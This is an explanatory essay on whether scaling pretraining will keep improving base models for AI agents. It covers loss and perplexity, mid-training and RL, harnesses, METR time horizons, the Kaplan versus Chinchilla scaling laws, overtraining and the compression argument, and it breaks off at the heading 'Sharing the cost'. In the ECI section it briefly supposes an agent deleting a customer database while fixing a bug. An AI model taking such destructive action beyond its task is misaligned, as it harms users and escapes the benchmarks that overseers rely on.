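# Will scaling keep producing general-purpose base models for autonomous agents?

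## How a base model is trained and turned into an agent

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool, and uses the result to choose the next one. Most agents in 2026 are built around a large language model. Developers first train this model to predict text and code, which produces the base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems, and connect it to tools. A base model is general-purpose in that the same one can become an agent for writing software, searching company filings or answering customers.

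Developers have improved base models largely by scaling, or training bigger models on more data with more computing power. They have also found designs that get more out of the same computing power. Researchers disagree about how long this will keep producing better base models, and whether better base models will keep producing better agents.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks produced by a program called a tokenizer. A short, common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. Code and punctuation are also split into tokens. The model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To predict a token, the computer combines the preceding tokens with the parameters through a huge number of multiplications and additions, each of which counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total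 number of FLOPs in a training run.

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion of them on any one token, a design called mixture of experts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active parameter per token, so training this model on a trillion tokens would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP.

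The training procedure is simple. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes it, a model starts with random parameters and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then slightly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats the process. Nobody labels the text or writes down rules of grammar, but the model can predict well only by learning the regularities in the text, some of which go beyond grammar. For example, it needs a fact to predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", and some understanding of how loops go wrong to predict the next token after "the test fails because the loop stops one item too".

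### Log-perplexity, worked once

Developers score these predictions with log-perplexity, also called the loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, a model might give the following (invented) probabilities to the words that actually come next.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
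|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The last column adds up to 10.127, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 2.53. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives the perplexity, 12.6. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were picking among 12 or 13 equally likely tokens. A better model might give "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 and leave the rest unchanged. Its log-perplexity would be 2.36 and its perplexity 10.6.

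The same number measures compression. With logarithms to base 2, the sum is 14.6 bits, which Greene explains is the smallest number of bits in which someone with the same model could store the sentence and recover it exactly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) emphasizes this equivalence and argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly use the intelligence that comes from training one very good compressor.

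Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. This makes it hard to compare models that use different tokenizers. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's published figures may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Scores from two companies are even harder to compare, because the test texts differ as well as the tokenizers.

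### From predicting text to fixing a bug

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but its program checks whether the total is greater than 50, so a customer who spends exactly 50 has to pay for delivery. Somebody files a report, called an issue, in the shop's code repository. The fix is to add one character, an equals sign after the greater-than sign. To make it, an agent has to find the right line among thousands of files, change it, and check that nothing else has broken.

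Pretraining supplies most of the knowledge for this, including the syntax of the programming language, the difference between ">" and ">=", and what a shop means by free delivery. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA started from the previous version's base model instead of random parameters. It trained that model on another trillion tokens by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Another 100 billion tokens improved its handling of Indian languages, and 35 billion more extended its context, the amount of text it can take in at once, to a million tokens. A base model at this stage has a lot of knowledge but is no use for fixing the bug. If a developer gives it the issue, it continues the text, quite possibly with a second complaint from another customer.

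Mid-training uses data that is closer to an agent's work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining data contains almost no records of agents at work. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes this gap as a mismatch between static files and real development, where a programmer edits, runs the tests and reacts to the results. Whole repositories and build logs are also often too long for ordinary pretraining, at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. NVIDIA addressed these problems with 65.4 billion tokens of mid-training. Issues paired with the patches that resolved them made up 41% of the mixture, whole repositories 20% and recorded agent sessions 10%, while a quarter repeated earlier training data. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but NVIDIA excluded tool outputs in the agent sessions from the loss so that the model learned to produce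 the agent's actions and not the tool outputs.

To measure the effect of mid-training, NVIDIA gave the model the same experimental fine-tuning with and without it. Mid-training raised the success rate on DeepSWE, NVIDIA's hardest test of long software tasks, from 6.4% to 10.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, the result depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The score barely changed with NVIDIA's usual harness (71.3% to 71.9%), but rose by an average of 8.6 points with five others. So mid-training mostly made the model less dependent on one familiar harness. It also lowered the score on a test of million-token contexts from 79.9 to 33.5, and NVIDIA needed 9 billion more tokens of training to restore it.

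Post-training begins with fine-tuning on worked examples. For the shop's bug, a suitable example would show a whole session of searching for "delivery", opening the file, writing a test that fails, changing the line, and running the test again. NVIDIA took many of its reasoning examples from other companies' models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also used this stage to teach Nemotron, until then a text-only model, to handle images and video.

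In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from examples. An automatic check, such as a test suite, checks whether each attempt worked, and training makes successful attempts more probable. An agent in training could fix the delivery bug in a way no example showed and still get the same reward. NVIDIA used RL on competitive programming and financial research, among other tasks, and added a round based on human preferences. It then trained specialist versions of the model and distilled their skills back into a single model.

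The finished model solves 51.8% of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, about the same as the mid-trained model after the experimental fine-tuning (51.7%). On DeepSWE, it solves 24.6%, up from 10.4%. The two versions had different fine-tuning mixtures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL, but it suggests that the gains from post-training are in the longer and harder tasks.

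A language model only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token. The harness turns the trained model into an agent by running the commands in that text. For example, if the text contains a command to search the repository for "delivery", the harness runs the search, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model's output indicates that the job is done or the run reaches a limit.

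The harness can substantially change a model's score without any change to its parameters. In NVIDIA's experiment, the version without mid-training solved 59.8% of SWE-bench Verified in a harness called Hermes and 48.4% in OpenAI's Codex. For the finished model, running several attempts in parallel and having the model check its own work raised the DeepSWE score from 24.6% to 34.5%. Raschka says that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. This is slightly oversimplified, since mid-training and RL also teach new habits, but it explains why a weak base model is hard to fix later.

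### Two yardsticks for the finished product

Loss describes the base model. For agents, the best-known measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

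p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve: if *b* were 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% would have a 30-minute horizon at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent with this horizon cannot necessarily do any two-hour job an employer might give it, because the tasks are self-contained, have clear, automatic marking, and almost all concern software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The human times are also those of a newcomer to the project. In a note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), one of the measure's main creators reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer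 use, and adds that some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before automating it makes sense. The existing tasks cannot measure that level of reliability.

Two reanalyses from late 2026 affect how the time horizons should be interpreted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human completion times were treated and found that the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore better evidence than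 any single model's score, but even the trend is in doubt at the top end, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the overlaps to work out how hard the benchmarks are relative to one another, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. This makes it possible to compare models years apart, even after the older tests have become too easy. An ECI value means little by itself, so Epoch has to convert it back into expected benchmark results to give it a concrete meaning. The score also doesn't show which abilities improved, and it leaves out cost and any failure that no benchmark tests for. For example, an agent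 might not score lower for deleting the customer database while fixing the delivery bug.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The expectation that scaling will keep producing better agents depends on three claims, any one of which could turn out to be false even if the other two are true.

One is that the inputs to pretraining will keep growing: computing power, data, and the efficiency with which developers use both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 each year, and training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips indefinitely.

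Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, predict that growing inputs will keep lowering the loss. Recent results are encouraging for scaling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The earlier slow progress is ambiguous, because extra inputs may have stopped helping or OpenAI may have been putting its effort elsewhere. A chart of loss against date cannot show which explanation is right, so Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute.

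The remaining claim is that lower loss will keep making better agents in many domains, not just programming. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't matter much. In a 1,000-token answer to the delivery bug, raising the probability of the crucial ">=" from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the average loss by only about 0.001, but whether the repair works depends on that token. Agents can also improve without a drop in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, which use RL to learn to work at length before answering. For open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ECI rises about half as fast at a fixed base-model perplexity as it does at the frontier. If that is right, roughly the other half of the frontier's rise accompanies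 better base models, but Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

People who expect scaled pretraining to remain the basis of agents, Pachocki among them, accept all three claims. Those who see diminishing returns mainly dispute that growing inputs will keep lowering the loss enough to justify the expense, and some also doubt that the inputs can keep growing. Those who think agents need a different basis dispute that lowering the loss leads to capable agents, because they think a model can keep improving at predicting text without becoming competent to act.

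## What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws let developers estimate the loss of a large training run before paying for it. Researchers train many small models, fit a curve to their losses, and extend the curve to the planned size. They can also use the curve to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training data. The two best-known attempts to work out this split for language models gave very different answers.

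### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, meaning that each doubling of one of these cut the loss by a fixed percentage. For parameters, the cut was 5%, as long as the model had enough data and compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

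Researchers are still studying why the curve should be a power law. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* traces part of it to interference between the features of text that a model represents. The features interfere because the model has to represent many more of them than its layers have dimensions. The loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the network's width.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while the amount of training data grows only as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on 1.8 times as much data. Several developers likewise prioritized model size over data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three were trained on roughly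 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) found that these models were far too big for their compute. The DeepMind group trained more than 400 models and estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between parameters and data. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, varied the model size within each of nine fixed compute budgets to find the best size, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. By these estimates, the best model size grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, so parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter.

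To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The compute budget was about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets in the valley experiment, so this was a success for extrapolation. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, which makes the test less clean.

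### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the discrepancy with the OpenAI group's results to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run. The OpenAI group used one schedule for all its models, so when it measured a model's loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still high. The model would have done better if its schedule had ended at that point. The group's results therefore understated how effective short training runs are.

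In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found that carefully lowering the learning rate isn't essential to the Chinchilla result. They reproduced the OpenAI law on two datasets, then removed its discrepancy with the Chinchilla result by correcting three other things.

One cause was that the OpenAI group left out the compute used by the network's last layer, which calculates a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With their vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a two-layer network of width 128 has about 6.4 million parameters in this layer and 0.4 million elsewhere. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this layer adds only about 5% to the parameter count. The omission made tiny models seem to use much less compute than they did. This lowered the apparent best size for small compute budgets, so the best size seemed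 to grow too fast as budgets increased.

Another correction concerned warmup, the start of a run, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The OpenAI group used 3,000 warmup steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in total. At 20 tokens per parameter, warmup would take up the entire training run of a 79-million-parameter model. The last correction was to tune the optimizer's settings separately for each scale. With all three corrections, the exponent for model size is about 0.50, according to the survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

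*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) supports the accounting explanation with a simulation. The simulation generated losses from the Chinchilla formula at the model sizes the OpenAI group had used. The OpenAI type of curve fit these losses better when the compute count left out the vocabulary layers, and the Chinchilla type fit better when the count included them.

### The formula and a worked example

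The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that come from the fit: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network of *N* parameters predicts less well than an ideal predictor. The term B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited sample of text. The exponents determine how quickly the penalties shrink. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the first penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and multiplying the amount of data by ten divides the second by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

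*E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. In theory it is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty left for a predictor with complete knowledge of how people write. Even such a predictor couldn't be sure that "chocolate" will follow "I really like", because people like many things. Researchers can't measure *E* directly, so they infer it from where the fitted curve seems to level off. Its value depends on the text and the tokenizer.

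The rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the compute for a run:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of training data. Predicting the token takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. A detailed count by Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with this rule to within 10% for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters.

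For Chinchilla, N^α is (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. D^β is (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. The table adds two larger models, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
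| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The reducible loss is the sum of the parameter and data terms. Using 100 times the compute halves it, from about 0.25 to 0.12, but lowers the total loss only from 1.94 to 1.81, or 6%. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.1, and its floor is 5.4. Another factor of 100 halves the reducible loss again but lowers the total by just 0.06. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2020, each factor of 100 takes almost three years. These figures are for an unchanged training recipe. A more efficient recipe changes the constants in the scaling law, so reaching the same loss takes less compute.

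These numbers can support optimism or pessimism about scaling. Using 100 times the compute lowers the total loss by only 6%, but most of that total is *E*, which no model could remove. The extra compute halves the reducible part, which is everything a model could still learn about predicting the text, and that reduction might matter a great deal.

The predicted loss depends heavily on the choice of formula. OpenAI's scaling law for compute has an exponent of 0.050 and no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually. Under that law, 100 times the compute always cuts the total loss by 21%. A loss of 1.94 would fall to 1.54, which is well below the lowest loss possible for any model under the Chinchilla formula.

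### How far to trust the constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the constants in the Chinchilla formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The Chinchilla paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the result was small enough to meet its stopping condition. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper gave such a precise range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455.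 Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs.

The next table compares the two sets of constants. The last two rows apply each to the first two models in the worked example.

| | Published fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |
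| Loss at Chinchilla's scale (reducible part) | 1.94 (0.25) | 1.97 (0.16) |
| Loss with 100 times the compute (reducible part) | 1.81 (0.12) | 1.89 (0.07) |

The refit supports the paper's practical advice. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the paper's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the main results hold under sizable perturbations.

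Predictions about the remaining room for improvement are much less robust. The two fits differ by only 0.03 at Chinchilla's scale, where data constrain them, but they disagree about how much of the loss is reducible. The published constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the larger model, slightly below the refit's floor of 1.82. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, a large fraction of the 0.07 of reducible loss that the refit predicts will remain after the hundredfold increase. Arguments from the formula that pretraining is close to its limit, or far from it, therefore rely on the floor, which is the constant that the data constrain least well for this purpose.

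Other forms of the equation add more uncertainty. In the Chinchilla formula, the parameter and data terms are independent, so extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a tiny model as for a huge one. *Skaling* (2026) drops this assumption by raising the sum of the two terms to an additional fitted power. At the compute of today's largest models, its best ratio of tokens to parameters differs from the Chinchilla ratio by a factor of 100. Statisticians call it a Rashomon effect when many different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the term to scaling laws.

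*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of this literature, concludes that the choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, but also uses a toy simulation to illustrate how tricky they are to fit in practice. The Chinchilla data also showed signs that long extrapolations might be unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at larger compute budgets, and different thirds of their data gave different trend lines. The second model in the worked example needs about 20,000 times the largest compute budget in their valley experiment.

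### Why developers overtrain

Training on 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but this ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. Many developers now train on far more tokens per parameter, a practice called overtraining. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they do this to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Suppose a developer wants to match Chinchilla's loss with a model half the size, at 35 billion parameters. According to the formula with the refitted constants, the smaller model needs about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, and 30% more training compute than Chinchilla. But running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the smaller model uses 70 billion fewer FLOP for every token it reads or writes. After about 2.5 trillion tokens, these savings equal the extra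 training compute. An agent that uses 100,000 tokens per task would reach that point after 25 million tasks, which a popular product could complete quickly.

Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for models that take less compute to run, because much of the running happens during training, before there is a product. Each attempt at a long software task can take many thousands of tokens, so a model that uses less compute per token can make more attempts with the same total compute.

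There is a limit to how far a developer can shrink the model and compensate with more data. Halving the model again, to 17.5 billion parameters, would take about 29 trillion tokens and more than five times Chinchilla's training compute to reach the same loss, because the model's small size alone would account for most of the reducible loss. A developer who accepts a slightly worse model can use 35 billion parameters without extra compute, since the loss at Chinchilla's original compute is only 0.005 higher.

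Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* that scaling laws can also predict the loss of overtrained models. But an overtrained model may have a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved. A series of releases can therefore show slow progress in loss because the developer chose models that are cheaper to run, even if scaling works as well as ever.

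### What a forecast of loss leaves out

A scaling law forecasts a model's loss on text like its training data. Early evidence about other kinds of text was reassuring. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that loss on text from outside the training distribution was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell in step with loss on the training distribution. The outside text was books and Wikipedia, though, which are much closer to web pages than a record of an agent editing files and reacting to failed tests is.

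The forecast also doesn't show which skills will improve. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, and did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. But it did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On BIG-bench, another set of tests, it did worse on 4 of 62 tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Some of these differences may be noise. Still, nobody could have predicted from the two losses alone that reading comprehension would improve a lot and formal logic wouldn't. Gadre and colleagues found that performance on downstream tasks also scales reliably, but a developer who wants an agent to handle refunds correctly needs a forecast for that particular skill.

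Finally, the law assumes a supply of fresh text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on less than one full pass through the data. They projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and that one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. A model trained repeatedly on the same text can start to memorize it. The formula has no term for this, but newer laws, such as the one in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026), include one.

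## The view that scaled pretraining will remain the basis of agents

A forecast of lower loss matters to people who build agents only if agents are still built on large pretrained models. Many researchers and companies expect they will be, and some of their arguments predate language-model agents.

### Many applications on one model

More than 100 researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). They defined it as a model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

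They saw foundation models as the latest step in a 30-year trend. In the 1990s, machine learning let many applications share a single learning algorithm, though experts still had to write features by hand for difficult language and vision tasks. From around 2010, deep learning let applications share the design of the network too. Foundation models let them share the trained model itself. In language processing, pretraining language models was one research area among several before 2019, but by 2021 developers were adapting almost all the best systems from a few models such as BERT and T5.

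Bommasani and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, the training labels come from the text itself, so developers can train on far more text than they could pay people to label. Second, scale produced abilities nobody had planned. GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, could attempt a new task from a description in its prompt, though its developers had neither trained it to do this nor expected it.

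They had in mind applications like search and question answering. To extend the idea to agents, its supporters also need to explain why predicting text should teach a model so much, and why other kinds of training can't replace it.

### Why prediction is compression

Pachocki's explanation is the compression argument, which holds that training a compressor produces intelligence and that most AI techniques are "harnessing" it. On this view, OpenAI's loss figures measure the source of the progress. Cotra and Denain found that those losses have fallen much faster since early 2026.

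The mathematical equivalence of prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes arithmetic coding, the usual way to turn a predictor into a compressor. To encode "I really like chocolate" with the same invented probabilities as before, the encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability, so "I" gets a slice 0.10 wide. It then divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same proportions as their probabilities. "Really" has a probability of 0.05, so its slice is 0.005 wide. "Like" narrows this to 0.002 and "chocolate" to 0.00004.

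Any number in the final slice identifies the whole sentence, because someone with the same model can repeat the divisions and see which slices the number falls in. Narrower slices take more digits to specify. For this one, 16 binary digits are always enough, slightly more than the theoretical minimum of 14.6. If a better model doubles the probability of "chocolate", the final slice is twice as wide and the minimum falls by exactly one bit. Lowering the log-perplexity is therefore equivalent to shortening the code.

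Linking this mathematics to intelligence requires an additional claim, that a compressor can make its code very short only by finding the rules that produced the data. Suppose a file contains a million sums of two four-digit numbers. A compressor that hasn't found the rule for addition needs about 14 bits to store each answer, or 1.7 megabytes in total. Once it finds the rule, it can replace all the answers with a short program, which also works on sums that aren't in the file. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) lists several researchers who have made similar arguments, including Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who used compression in 2023 to explain why learning from unlabelled data works.

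Delétang and colleagues found evidence for it. They used Chinchilla, which DeepMind had trained mainly on text, to compress small greyscale pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. It reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, which is designed for images, reduced them to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so it had to pick up the patterns from the preceding bytes of each 2,048-byte piece. Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia expanded the images to about twice their original size. Those models differed from Chinchilla in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

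These figures, however, leave out the size of the compressor. The language model Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, shrinks a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the model takes up 14 gigabytes. A sceptic could say that a model this large has stored a lot of text and learned few rules.

*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a system that avoids the problem. Its model starts from only 4.33 megabytes of pretrained parameters and keeps learning as it compresses the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so nobody has to send the finished model. The system compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 megabytes, including the decoder and the initial parameters. Gzip, a common compression program, needs about three times as much.

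The objection is much weaker for models at commercial scale. According to *MAI-1*, a technical note on Microsoft's models, the company trained MAI-Base-1, which has about a trillion parameters, on 30 trillion tokens. The model occupies about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the text occupies about 120 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token, so the model may have memorized some passages but can't be a copy of the text.

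The compression argument is weakest at the step from knowing to doing. *tufazip* also quotes the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". By that definition, a perfect predictor of text hasn't achieved anything until something turns its predictions into choices. Don't Worry About the Vase similarly objects that perplexity, as a measure of progress, leaves out post-training and so misses at least half the picture. Pachocki's word "harnessing" is compatible with both points, since it implies that other methods are needed too. The claim is that those methods have little to work with unless pretraining comes first.

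### Why reinforcement learning needs a pretrained start

RL depends on the model's own successes. If every attempt fails, all of them earn zero reward, and training has nothing to reinforce.

Suppose a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, and the automatic check only shows whether the final result works. A model that gets each choice right 10% of the time will succeed on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second. A model that gets each choice right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 87 attempts, which is often enough for RL to reinforce the choices that worked.

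| Chance of getting each choice right | Attempts per success, 20 choices | Attempts per success, 40 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 80% | 87 | 7,500 |
| 90% | 8 | 68 |
| 95% | 3 | 8 |

The table also suggests why better base models would remain useful. If a task doubles in length, a model needs to be right about 90% of the time to match the 80% model's earlier success rate. Developers who want to use RL on longer tasks therefore need a better base model or far more attempts.

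The example is harsher than most real training. It assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, whereas an agent can often notice a failing test and go back. It also assumes that feedback comes only at the end. If a check followed every choice and the model could retry, even the 10% model would need only ten tries per choice on average, or 200 altogether. But somebody has to build those checks, and for many jobs nobody knows how to grade the intermediate steps.

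A more serious gap is that the argument shows only that RL needs a decent start, not that the start has to come from a huge and varied body of text. Recordings of experts doing one particular job might be enough for an agent that does only that job. Singh (2026), the pretraining lead at the model developer Arcee AI, addresses part of this gap in the talk *The Base Model is Dead*, citing research suggesting that RL can combine simple skills into harder ones, provided the base model has already been exposed to the simple ones. The Go program AlphaGo is the usual example of RL surpassing what a system had learned from people. Singh leaves open whether language models could do the same, because human language is an exceptionally broad thing to learn through RL alone.

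### How early RL can begin

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tested how much pretraining a model needs before RL. The researchers pretrained a model with a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy in three ways: with RL alone, with fine-tuning on worked solutions, and with fine-tuning followed by RL.

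RL worked surprisingly early. After 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and RL raised this to about 18%. That 2% is one in 50, not far from the one in 87 in the example above, so this is roughly where the exploration argument implies RL should start working. From about 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did better than fine-tuning on GSM8K and matched the combination of fine-tuning and RL when each model had one attempt per question.

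Before that point, the results depended heavily on chance. The researchers repeated the early RL runs with four random seeds and reported the best one, because some runs produced no improvement. Failed runs were also hard to spot. In one comparison, the training rewards looked nearly identical for a good run and a bad one, but the test scores were far apart.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, RL alone raised scores by 5 to 10 points but never caught up with fine-tuning on worked solutions, even when it started from the last copies. In a separate experiment on the easier type of question, giving the model 64 attempts per question in training, rather than five, made little difference to the final score.

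So RL can begin before pretraining finishes, at least for a small model learning school mathematics. The model still needed billions of tokens of pretraining before RL was effective, and on harder problems pretraining alone was not enough. *RL Excursions* notes that other projects now apply RL objectives directly to pretraining data, but often begin with a model that has already learned to predict the next token.

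### Sharing the cost

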